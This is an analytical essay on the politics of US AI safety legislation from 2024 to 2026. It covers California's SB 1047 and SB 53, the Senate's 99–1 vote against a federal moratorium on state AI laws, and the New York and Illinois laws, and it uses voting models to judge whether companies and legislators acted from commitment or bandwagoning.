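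Google and Meta each raised concerns in letters to Wiener, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Several trade and policy groups urged a veto even after the amendments, calling the bill "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted", according to R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill*.

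Elon Musk endorsed the bill in late August. It would have covered his own company, xAI, so he is a doubtful example of Yandle's bootleggers, even though he was suing OpenAI at the time. By Kennard's formula, xAI would have gained only if compliance cost its rivals more than twice as much as it cost xAI. Compliance would probably have cost OpenAI less than xAI, because OpenAI had already published a safety framework and xAI had not.

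The most prominent opponents outside the industry were California Democrats in Congress. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats 2024). On 15 August she and seven colleagues took their objections to Newsom, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Speaker of the Assembly that the amendments had brought "great improvements" but that they still opposed the bill. They thought the science of testing AI systems was too immature to support such a law, that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly, and that Congress should decide these matters.

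They still opposed the bill after it was rewritten because the changes addressed neither the complaint about evidence nor the one about Congress. Opposing a bill from their own party did them some political harm, though probably not much, since both represented districts in or near Silicon Valley and the largest companies there also opposed it.

Two former OpenAI researchers publicly criticised the company's opposition to the bill (DailyAI, *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill*, 2024), and Chun and colleagues count Call to Lead, an open letter from AI company employees, among the bill's supporters. Current employees who sign a letter against their employer's position risk more than any of the companies did by writing theirs, so these signatures are some of the better evidence of commitment in the case.

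### The votes

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May, and the Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records another 15 Assembly members as not voting. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 on 29 August.

Most of the 15 members who did not vote on SB 1047 seem to have been in or near the chamber. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists 13 of them in the roll call on the next bill. One of the 13 was presiding during the vote on SB 1047. The other 12, six Democrats and six Republicans, voted on the next bill but not on SB 1047. A bill needs 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly to pass, so abstaining has the same effect as voting "no" without putting the member on record against the bill. The 16 "no" votes came from nine Republicans and seven Democrats, and two Republicans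 voted in favour.

Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the Assembly vote as 41–9, but the official count in the Journal is 48–16. The lower figure may be from before the roll closed. If so, the bill had just reached the 41 votes it needed, and the remaining votes split seven to seven. A bandwagon should have produced more late votes for the winning side.

The Senate vote shifted against the likely winner. The "no" votes rose from one in May to nine in August, though amendments had made the bill milder and its odds in the Legislature had, if anything, improved. The alternative to a state law hadn't changed, since Congress had passed nothing, and no major incident or test result had changed the evidence about risk. But the bill was getting more attention. Lofgren told Wiener that she had not expected the bill "to move quickly", and some senators may have let it through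 in May on the same assumption. The "yes" votes fell by only two, so most of the new opponents had probably not voted the first time.

### The governor's consent

Newsom (2024) gave different reasons from the companies. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, though smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it imposed strict standards on a large system's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the main argument of OpenAI and of Lofgren and Eshoo, that the state had no role.

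Political scientists analyse such a conflict as veto bargaining. It works like Romer and Rosenthal's spending votes, with the legislature as the proposer and the governor as the voter. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) added the override, which lets two thirds of each house pass a bill over a veto. If legislators are ranked from the one who wants the strictest rules to the one who wants the loosest, an override depends on the legislator who completes the two thirds, counting from the strict end. If that legislator prefers the bill to the fallback, the legislature can ignore the governor. Otherwise, it has to offer something the governor will sign.

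Governor Newsom was the pivotal actor because SB 1047 lacked the votes to override his veto. An override in California takes 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill received 30 votes in the Senate but only 48 in the Assembly, and the other six would have had to come from members who had voted against it or had not voted.

An illustrative scale from 0 to 10, not based on measurements, shows what sort of bill Newsom might have signed. The July bill is at 7, the August bill at 5 and the fallback at 0. If Newsom's ideal point is 2, he signs anything up to 4 and vetoes the August bill, because 5 is farther from 2 than 0 is. In that case, the sponsors would have done better to offer 4. If his ideal point is 3, he signs anything up to 6, including the August bill. The sponsors had to guess his ideal point, since he had not announced a decision. In August, the Center for AI Safety's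 *AI Safety Newsletter #40* described his decision as "still up in the air". Romer and Rosenthal's official does better than the sponsors partly because that official knows what the voters want.

Newsom may also have expected a fallback higher than 0. He promised in his veto message to work with the Legislature on another approach, and California enacted a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. Suppose that in September 2024 he expected a bill at about 3 the following year. With an ideal point of 2, he would have refused anything above 3, including the bill at 4 that he would have signed if the alternative had been no law. The prospect of another attempt makes a governor harder to satisfy, and waiting means a year without rules.

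The scale leaves out part of Newsom's argument, though. Covering smaller dangerous models would widen the law, while exempting low-risk uses would narrow it. Wiener's August amendments met many of Anthropic's complaints about enforcement but still used cost and computing power to decide which models the bill covered, the feature Newsom criticised first. Either the sponsors had bargained with the wrong party or Newsom's stated objection was not the decisive one. Before criticising the bill, Newsom mentions in his message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

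### Were the votes cheap?

A legislator who expects a veto can vote for a bill to be seen supporting it, without having to live with the law. Political scientists call this position-taking. In the support formula, an expected veto lowers m, the chance that one vote decides the outcome, and so gives less weight to the legislator's own opinion of the text. A Democrat who privately disliked SB 1047 but expected a veto could vote for it to please Wiener or the bill's supporters, with almost no downside.

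The Legislature let SB 1047 lapse without overriding the veto. It had 60 days, excluding joint recesses, to consider an override (California State Assembly, 2024). Its failure to override is weak evidence of indifference, because the Legislature has not overridden a governor's veto since about 1980.

The abstentions suggest that voting for the bill in August carried political risk. If members had been sure of a veto and nobody had been pressing them, the six Democrats who abstained could have voted "yes" without consequence. But Newsom had not said what he would do, and eight Democratic members of Congress, as well as Pelosi, had opposed the bill. A Democrat who voted for it risked helping it become law and annoying powerful colleagues. The 46 Democratic votes in the Assembly are therefore better evidence of conviction than the Senate's 32–1 vote in May, when opposition had hardly formed.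 They are weak evidence of how many of the 46 would have voted the same way if the governor had directly asked them not to, because he made no such request in public.

### Anthropic's conditional support

Between 23 July and 21 August, the text of the bill changed a great deal, and in the places Anthropic had complained about. The alternative to the bill did not change. Amodei thought Congress would probably not act in time, so without a California law there would have been no binding law at all. There was also no new evidence about risk. Anthropic predicted serious misuse in the near future in both letters, and wrote in the August one that it could be as little as one to three years away.

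The bill's odds are harder to assess. It had cleared the Appropriations Committee, which improved its chances in the Assembly, but on the same day the eight House Democrats wrote to Newsom opposing it. OpenAI, Google and Meta were all critical. Anthropic was not joining an obvious winner, and the amended text best explains its move. Anthropic also resembles the firm at 3 in the first section, which gained only one step from the amended bill. Such a small gain would fit Amodei's lukewarm verdict.

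Conditional support makes it easier to tell commitment from bandwagoning. An actor that writes "support if amended" has said in advance what would change its mind, so others can check the amended text against its list, as in the table above. Anthropic's letter gave Wiener amendments to bargain over, while OpenAI's proposed none. Stating conditions also lowers c, the penalty for reversing a public position, because moving when the conditions are met is not a reversal. That makes it easier for an honest actor to move, but an opportunist can benefit too.

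On the favourable reading, Anthropic stated its terms, got about half of them, and then partly endorsed the bill. It did so while its main competitors were hostile to the bill, which would have bound Anthropic too. The liability Anthropic proposed in July was a real burden, since it would have covered catastrophes that other people caused with a company's model.

The unfavourable reading rests on Anthropic's requests, nearly all of which weakened the bill, much as employers had sought concessions over Social Security. Anthropic wanted enforcement to come mainly after a catastrophe rather than before one, and a commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, found this passage of the letter "particularly concerning". The worry is reasonable, because a lawsuit cannot undo mass casualties, and the damages might exceed what the company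 could pay. Anthropic already had a safety plan, had applied it to two product launches, and called the burden reasonable, so it could also expect lower costs than a rival without a plan. But OpenAI and Google had similar plans, so the bill would not have given Anthropic much of an advantage over its closest competitors.

Anthropic's August letter may have committed the company to little, because it did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. Anthropic could take credit for constructive engagement if he signed, and a veto would not go against anything it had requested. A company determined to see the bill become law would have asked him to sign it.

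I'd put more weight on the favourable reading of the change itself.

Anthropic endorsed the bill after amendments that matched its complaints, and those amendments explain the move better than the bill's prospects do. The episode doesn't show whether Anthropic would have kept its endorsement if doing so had hurt the company, because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill 39 days after Anthropic's letter.

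## The US Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws in 2025

Newsom's veto stopped SB 1047, but state legislators kept writing AI bills, and much of the technology industry asked Congress to block them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had proposed a pause on state AI laws in May 2024. A year later, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws into President Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The ban covered nearly every state rule on AI, and the package contained no federal rules to replace them. On the earlier 0-to-10 scale, the ban would have kept the whole country near 0 until 2035.

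The House passed the package by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). Members were voting on taxes, immigration and much else, so the result is poor evidence of what they thought of the ban. According to NOTUS, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican whose vote alone would have defeated the package, later said she would have voted against it if she had known it included the ban.

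### The broadband condition

Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, can remove provisions that have too little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on $500 million of new broadband grants. A state that took the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years.

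Critics feared that this wording also endangered the states' shares of an existing $42.5 billion broadband programme. Cruz revised the wording in late June, after the parliamentarian reopened her ruling. Under the revision, a state risked its existing funds only if it accepted some of the new money, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The offer would have tempted poor rural states most. Montana's share of the existing programme equals 22 per cent of its state budget, compared with 0.3 per cent for New York.

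Few Republican senators had committed themselves before the last compromise collapsed on 30 June. By then, the Texas Tribune (2025), NOTUS and several other outlets had reported the views of 18 of the 53, though others may have spoken elsewhere.

| Reported position | Republican senators |
|---|---|
| Against the ban | Blackburn, Cramer, Hawley, Johnson, Paul |
| Concerned about it | Cornyn, Rick Scott |
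| For it | Cruz, Moreno, Rounds |
| Leaning towards it | Grassley, Lummis |
| Undecided, or not following it | Banks, Britt, Curtis, Daines, Graham, Mullin |

Only eight of the 18 had taken a definite side. Markwayne Mullin of Oklahoma told NOTUS that he had been "so focused on my lane that I haven't paid attention to that". Rand Paul of Kentucky objected on principle to "the federal government telling the states what to do on any issue", according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025). The same reports name six Democrats as critics, so about 14 senators were on record. The Tribune expected most of the 47 Democrats to vote to remove the ban. According to a Punchbowl News count quoted by Townhall, four Republican opponents and all 47 Democrats would be enough to remove it.

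### What companies and state officials wanted

Most of the companies that wanted Congress to override state laws had also asked for federal rules or standards. In their submissions to the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed a voluntary federal framework and Google a national framework for frontier models, as Obsolete reported. The trade group TechNet suggested pausing state laws on frontier models until national standards existed. Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz asked for fewer federal rules. Microsoft's submission did not mention preemption, yet Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) lists Microsoft with Meta among the companies for which the ban on state AI laws was the top priority. A company may have asked for modest federal rules only because it didn't expect to get a ban without them.

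Anthropic belonged to TechNet, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban as "far too blunt an instrument". He objected that it would leave the country with neither state rules nor a national policy. He had made a similar argument about SB 1047 a year earlier, when he wrote that Congress would probably not act in time. His position therefore stayed the same as the odds changed, even while his largest competitors were asking for preemption.

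The strongest pressure on undecided Republicans came from their own party. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to congressional leaders on 27 June asking them to drop the ban. Judging by the list in Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025), all of the eight senators in the last two rows of the table except Jim Banks of Indiana came from states whose governors signed. All eight had expressed their reported views before the letter went out.

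Forty state attorneys general also opposed the ban, according to *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz's AI Moratorium Gains Momentum* by Public Citizen, which campaigned against it. More than 260 legislators from all 50 states signed another letter opposing the ban. Child-safety groups and parents joined them, including Megan Garcia, who blames a chatbot for her teenage son's suicide. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports that the conservative activist Mike Davis urged listeners of Steve Bannon's podcast to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" and texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral.

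### A deal that lasted a day

On Sunday 29 June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the ban's main Republican opponents. It cut the ban to five years and allowed states to keep enforcing generally applicable laws on matters such as children's online safety or the use of a person's voice and likeness, as long as those laws dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" (Congressional Record, 2025).

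This condition undermined the exemptions. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, makes people liable for using AI to copy a singer's voice without permission. An AI company could have argued in court that the law placed an undue burden on its systems, or that a law aimed at AI was not generally applicable. Critics raised these problems at once. By Monday night, Blackburn had abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in an amendment to remove the whole provision.

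Blackburn changed sides twice in about two days. She first moved after the text was changed in the places she had complained about. The text did not change again before her second move, but by then she had learned more about what it would do, or had heard from more people who disliked it. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported in May that she wanted no moratorium until Congress had passed a federal law of its own, and she repeated that condition when she left the deal. She therefore departed from her stated position when she agreed to the compromise, and returned to it when she filed the amendment.

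Leaving also put her other legislation at risk. Cruz decides which bills his committee takes up, and one lobbyist told Axios (2025) that her withdrawal had halted the remaining momentum for the Kids Online Safety Act, which she had promoted for years. But she had support at home from Tennessee's governor and the Nashville music industry, and that August she announced her own run for governor. Her reversal is reasonable evidence of commitment, though weaker than it would be if Tennessee had supported the ban.

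Cruz's claim to the Senate that the compromise "would have passed easily" is doubtful. Even without Blackburn, the other four declared Republican opponents and the 47 Democrats had 51 votes, so the compromise needed to win over at least one of them.

### The roll call

The vote came after 4 a.m. on 1 July. Cruz withdrew the compromise, remarked that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call. The amendment passed 99–1, with Cruz voting in favour (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the ban. He also opposed the wider budget package and had just decided to retire, so voting alone could do him little harm.

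### Why 99 votes, when 51 would do

William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that winning coalitions should be no larger than necessary. If nine people divide $90 by majority vote, five winners can take $18 each, but six would get only $15 each, so the five have no reason to admit a sixth. The argument assumes that the winners gain exactly what the losers lose and that everyone knows how the others will vote. Riker expected organisers who were unsure of their support to recruit a few extra members as insurance. Josh Hawley of Missouri, another leading opponent of the ban, did say in late June that he didn't know whether enough Republicans would back an amendment. That uncertainty might explain a coalition of 55 or 60 votes, but it is unlikely to explain one of 99.

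Riker's argument also fits this vote badly because a state's freedom to regulate AI isn't a fixed sum for the winners to divide, so a 99th senator joining the majority took nothing from the other 98.

Tim Groseclose and James Snyder's *Buying Supermajorities* (1996) showed that a larger coalition can cost less to buy than a smaller one. In their model, one side makes offers to legislators, and the other side sees those offers before trying to outbid them. Suppose nine legislators don't care whether a bill passes, five votes pass it, and its opponents will spend any amount below 12 to defeat it. The supporters must then make offers that would cost the opponents at least 12 to overcome.

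| Legislators recruited | Number the opponents must win back | Offer to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 12 | 60 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 36 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 28 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| 9 | 5 | 2.4 | 21.6 |

With only five recruits, the opponents can defeat the bill by winning back any one of them, so every recruit needs an offer of 12. With all nine members recruited, the opponents must win back five, so an offer of 2.4 each is enough. Recruiting all nine costs about a third as much as recruiting a bare majority.

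Adding members stops saving money when the remaining ones need more to support the bill. If two of the nine dislike the bill and each needs an extra 5 to support it, an eighth member brings the total to 29, so the supporters do best to stop at seven.

According to Obsolete, campaigners feared that the majority leader, John Thune, would restore the ban in a late "wraparound" amendment, which a majority party tends to pass on a party-line vote. If the Senate had struck the ban by 51–49, Thune would have needed to win back only one senator, because the Vice President breaks ties. After the 99–1 vote, he would have needed to win back 49. That gave Blackburn a practical reason to insist on a roll call, whatever her other motives.

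There is no sign that Blackburn and Cantwell made concessions to win the extra votes. Most of those votes seem to have come after Cruz gave up on the ban, through the kind of position-taking that David Mayhew described in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974). A senator who still wanted the ban at 4 a.m. could no longer save it, and voting to keep it would only have given a future opponent material for an attack ad. The ACLU (2025) had also told senators that it would count a vote on removing the ban in its public ratings of them.

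Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming are the best test among individual senators, because they had leaned towards the ban on 26 June. Grassley said then, "I think I'm going to support the effort to preempt", as quoted in Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). Five days later both voted to remove it. The compromise had been proposed and dropped in between, so they were again voting on Cruz's ten-year version. Removing the ban would still leave the state laws in force, and no new evidence about AI risk had appeared, but the ban had become far less likely to pass.

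That points towards bandwagoning, with two qualifications. Both senators' governors had signed the letter of 27 June, and the senators may have learned something from it about opinion in their states. Lummis had also said that she would probably stay with Cruz's line of thinking, and Cruz voted to remove the ban.

The budget package also gave Republicans a reason to drop the ban that had little to do with AI. Greene had said she would vote against the package if it returned to the House with the ban, and the House had passed the first version by a single vote. A Republican who liked the ban but cared more about tax cuts could sensibly give up the ban. The package then passed the Senate 51–50 and the House 218–214 without the ban, according to Inside Privacy.

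### Whether the 99 held

By November 2025 the White House was trying to get a moratorium into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, with the support of House Republican leaders. Thune, who had voted to remove the ban in July, now said that "both sides are kind of dug in" in the Senate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. The Senate would not have been divided in this way if 99 senators had been firmly against preemption. On 20 November the Democrats Markey and Warren urged their colleagues to oppose any defence bill that contained the moratorium, which suggests they were not sure that every Democrat would oppose it either.

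Negotiators left the moratorium out. Hawley, Blackburn and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin were still defending state laws at that point, according to IBTimes UK's *Republicans Split Over AI Rules*. All three had opposed the ban in June, before the ban was losing. Their stand in November is better evidence of commitment than their votes in July, because the White House was by then openly asking for a moratorium, while Trump had said nothing specific in public about the July ban.

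In December 2025 Trump acted without Congress, signing an executive order that directed his administration to list state AI laws for the Attorney General to challenge in court. States with such laws could lose broadband funding, according to the Associated Press, a condition close to the one Cruz had tried to write into the budget package. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so its effect depends on the courts and on how much the states fear losing the money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law overriding many state AI rules.

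Cruz, who attended the signing of the December order, never claimed to have changed his mind, and his July vote conceded that he had lost. Blackburn voted to strike one form of preemption in July, but in March 2026 she proposed another in a draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would replace some state AI laws with federal ones and add federal protections for children and performers. Unlike the earlier text, it contained the kind of federal law she had demanded in May 2025 as a condition for blocking state laws.

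The same distinction applies to other senators among the 99 who later supported preemption. The 2025 ban would not have replaced the state laws with anything, while a Senate draft of September 2026 would override them but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A senator could oppose the ban and support the draft without changing their view. Support for the defence-bill moratorium would be harder to reconcile with a vote to strike the ban, but the Senate never voted on that moratorium separately, so there is no roll call to show which senators had changed position.

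## California's SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it

When the US Senate removed the ban on state AI laws on 1 July 2025, the California Senate had already passed Scott Wiener's new bill, SB 53, by 37–0. The bill then dealt mostly with whistleblowers at AI companies. Wiener expanded it that month to regulate frontier developers more broadly, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) recounts. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the same pattern.

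### From the governor's report to the final text

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Its June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose how they assess risks, that developers and the public report serious incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders check companies' safety claims. Wiener built SB 53 around these recommendations.

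SB 53 places its full duties on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with every new model. Each must also report a serious incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in danger. Companies with less revenue that train equally large models must publish a much shorter report. Each large company writes its own plan, and the state can fine it for breaking that plan, but SB 53 sets no safety standard. It therefore scores about 3 on the 0-to-10 scale, compared with 5 for the final version of SB 1047.

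Legislators cut the bill heavily in its last weeks. The cuts are clear from comparing two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one from July and the other, *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September.

| Before the September amendments | After them |
|---|---|
| Outside audits every year from 2030 | No audits |
| Maximum penalty of $10 million | $1 million |
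| Revenue threshold of $100 million | $500 million |
| Attorney general can redefine which developers the law covers | A state department advises the Legislature |
| Contractors protected as whistleblowers | Employees only, and only those who work on safety risks |
| Companies publish risk assessments of models they use internally | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Theft of a model's weights always reportable | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured |

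One change instead broadened the bill's definition of a catastrophe. The July text set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the September text lowered the casualty figure to 50.

The committee itself had added the audits in July, following the working group's advice, and had delayed them until 2030 so an auditing industry could develop. The San Francisco Public Press later found that the new whistleblower rules excluded most people who work at AI companies, and that Wiener seemed unfamiliar with some of the changes to his bill.

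The revenue threshold also went against the report, which warned that small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. Newsom had made much the same complaint about SB 1047, yet he signed SB 53, which selects models by computing power and then narrows the group further by revenue. His complaint about smaller models therefore probably didn't decide the 2024 veto, although SB 53 does direct the state to review its definitions every year. The strictness of SB 1047 is a better explanation. His signature gives only a rough idea of his ideal point, because with a fallback of 0, anyone whose ideal point is above 1.5 prefers a law at 3.

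### Anthropic's endorsement

By the September hearing, SB 53 had the support of its three sponsors (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action), unions, child-safety groups, the University of California and one frontier developer, Anthropic. The committee's summary listed two opponents, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, and three groups opposed unless the bill was amended, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. The full register listed five opponents and four groups opposed unless amended, but the committee warned that some might not have had time to reconsider after the latest changes.

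Anthropic announced its support for the bill on Monday 8 September, three days after its text was narrowed. KQED (2025) reported that the bill had to reach Newsom by that Friday. The Senate gave final approval on Saturday 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The endorsement became public too late to influence the text, and it probably made little difference to the Legislature. The bill had cleared Wiener's own chamber unanimously and this committee 10–0, and it passed its final Senate vote with eight more votes than the 21 it needed. The eight senators who voted against it had not necessarily changed their minds, since they had voted on a much smaller bill in the spring. Newsom was again the pivotal actor, and he didn't sign for another three weeks. The endorsement came early enough to be useful to him because it showed that a large California developer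 could accept the law.

The question about the text has the clearest answer of the four. SB 53 allows 15 days for reporting an incident and doesn't make cloud companies check their customers, two requests from Anthropic that Wiener had not met in 2024. Anthropic (2025) praised it for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The alternative was still no law at all, and Congress was again discussing a federal ban, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). Newsom was more likely to sign than in 2024 because his own experts had supplied the outline. The timing is a little suspicious, but the text is enough to explain Anthropic's support.

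Anthropic also asked for a stronger law than it got. It wanted companies to disclose more about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules, a power that the September amendments had just taken from the attorney general. Employers who accommodated Social Security, by contrast, asked for a weaker law. Anthropic had made no request of Newsom in 2024, but it now urged California to pass the bill.

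Endorsing SB 53 required little sacrifice from Anthropic. The company said the requirements would formalise what it and several rivals already did, and argued that without them companies might cut back on safety disclosures to compete. A company that already publishes a plan gives up only the freedom to stop publishing one. The endorsement is therefore decent evidence of what Anthropic wanted, but weak evidence of how much it would give up to get it.

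### OpenAI's letter and the trade associations

OpenAI did not take a public position on SB 53 by name. On 11 August its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom about state regulation in general. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code, and it already had a federal agreement, so under this proposal it could have met California's requirements without doing anything new.

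In the letter, which OpenAI (2025) published, Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers and warned against a "patchwork" of state rules. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thought this was insincere because OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for the federal regulation it claimed to prefer. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that he suspected the real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

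The final text contains a much narrower version of Lehane's idea. California's emergency services office may accept federal rules in place of its own, but only if they are at least as strict and concern catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the letter influenced this provision. There is more evidence of OpenAI's influence on the September cuts, since a Politico story that KQED linked to reported apparent input from the company.

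Meta and Google wrote to Wiener in their own names about SB 1047. In 2025 neither appeared on the committee's register, but Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill* reported that both belonged to trade groups that opposed SB 53. In the support formula, a company that speaks only through an association keeps c, the cost of reversing, close to zero, because it has no position of its own to retract if the bill becomes law.

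An association's letter also doesn't reliably show what any one member wants, as Swenson argued about the National Association of Manufacturers. TechNet opposed SB 53 unless amended, and Anthropic had been a member earlier that year. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association jointly objected that the bill left out small developers of dangerous models, whereas OpenAI had asked Newsom to leave small developers out. The associations may have been sincere, since the working group agreed with them, but covering startups would also have lost the bill some supporters.

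### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, before SB 53 reached its final form. RAISE gave companies 72 hours to report an incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These terms made it stricter than SB 53, perhaps a 4 on the scale.

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought that text close to California's law, then signed the act in December 2025, with the changes in an amending bill, S.8828. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the removal of an audit requirement during the negotiations to heavy influence from industry. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the act still requires one audit, when a developer first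 becomes large enough to be covered.

OpenAI pressed Hochul to follow California, according to Terms.Law (2026). In a May 2026 interview, Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, Lehane called governors "incredibly important" and described Newsom and Hochul as sensitive to the harm a strict law might do to their states' AI business. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered his decisions. Nathan Calvin, who campaigned for SB 1047 and now works at the advocacy group Encode AI, said in the same article that OpenAI had worked to weaken SB 53 and the RAISE Act. By then, a political fund partly funded by OpenAI's president was also spending against the RAISE Act's lead sponsor.

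Hochul had more power than Newsom used in 2024, when he could only sign or veto SB 1047. A governor who can trade a signature for amendments makes the final offer, and the legislature, like the voter in Romer and Rosenthal's model, must accept it or keep the status quo. If RAISE's sponsors had refused a law at 3, a veto would have left New York with no law, so they had good reason to accept even if they still preferred 4.

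### Illinois, where the laboratories disagreed and then agreed

In February 2026 an Illinois senator introduced SB 3444, which OpenAI supported. The bill would have protected a frontier developer from liability when its model contributed to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, if the company had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. PPC Land (2026) noted that a developer could skip the plan for a new model if it didn't foresee a material difference from one it had already assessed.

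Anthropic opposed SB 3444 in April. Its head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which required safety and child-protection plans and made developers liable for serious harm to children. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has helped write liability bills, told Munis that SB 3444's approach was "pretty indefensible" because companies would get near-total protection in return for very little.

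The shield would also have covered Anthropic, so Anthropic was turning down something valuable. Its position also matches the shared liability it had proposed for SB 1047. Rejecting the shield is better evidence of commitment than supporting SB 53. But Anthropic may not have given up much, because experts already thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

By the middle of May both companies were supporting a third bill, SB 315. It closely follows SB 53 and the RAISE Act and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which California had taken out. The Senate passed it 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law takes effect in 2027 and the audits start in 2028. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens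 can't sue under the law.

Calvin had expected OpenAI to push for a copy of the California and New York laws without audits, and said he was pleasantly surprised. But the audit is modest, since it checks whether a company follows its own plan, not whether the plan is any good. Some existing plans are also too vague to check. The NYU Stern centre gave the example of a company saying that it "may also solicit external expert input". Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, wants outside evaluators to judge the risks of the models themselves.

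Unlike the two laboratories, the trade associations NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 315. TechNet, another trade association, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. According to a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately respond to requests for comment when the House voted.

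### Reverse federalism

Lehane calls this strategy "reverse federalism". Companies that want uniform rules normally ask Congress to set them, but because Congress is deadlocked, OpenAI asks large states to pass matching laws. These would amount to a national standard in practice and give Congress a text to adopt later. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) says states should copy requirements for a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits, and warns against "policy creep" beyond that list. Illinois legislators estimated that their state, New York and California account for about 40 per cent of the US AI market.

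Lehane took the model from data privacy, where technology companies got near-identical laws passed in many states. That precedent fits poorly with the second half of the plan, because Congress has never passed a federal privacy law. Many privacy advocates also saw the state laws as too favorable to the industry.

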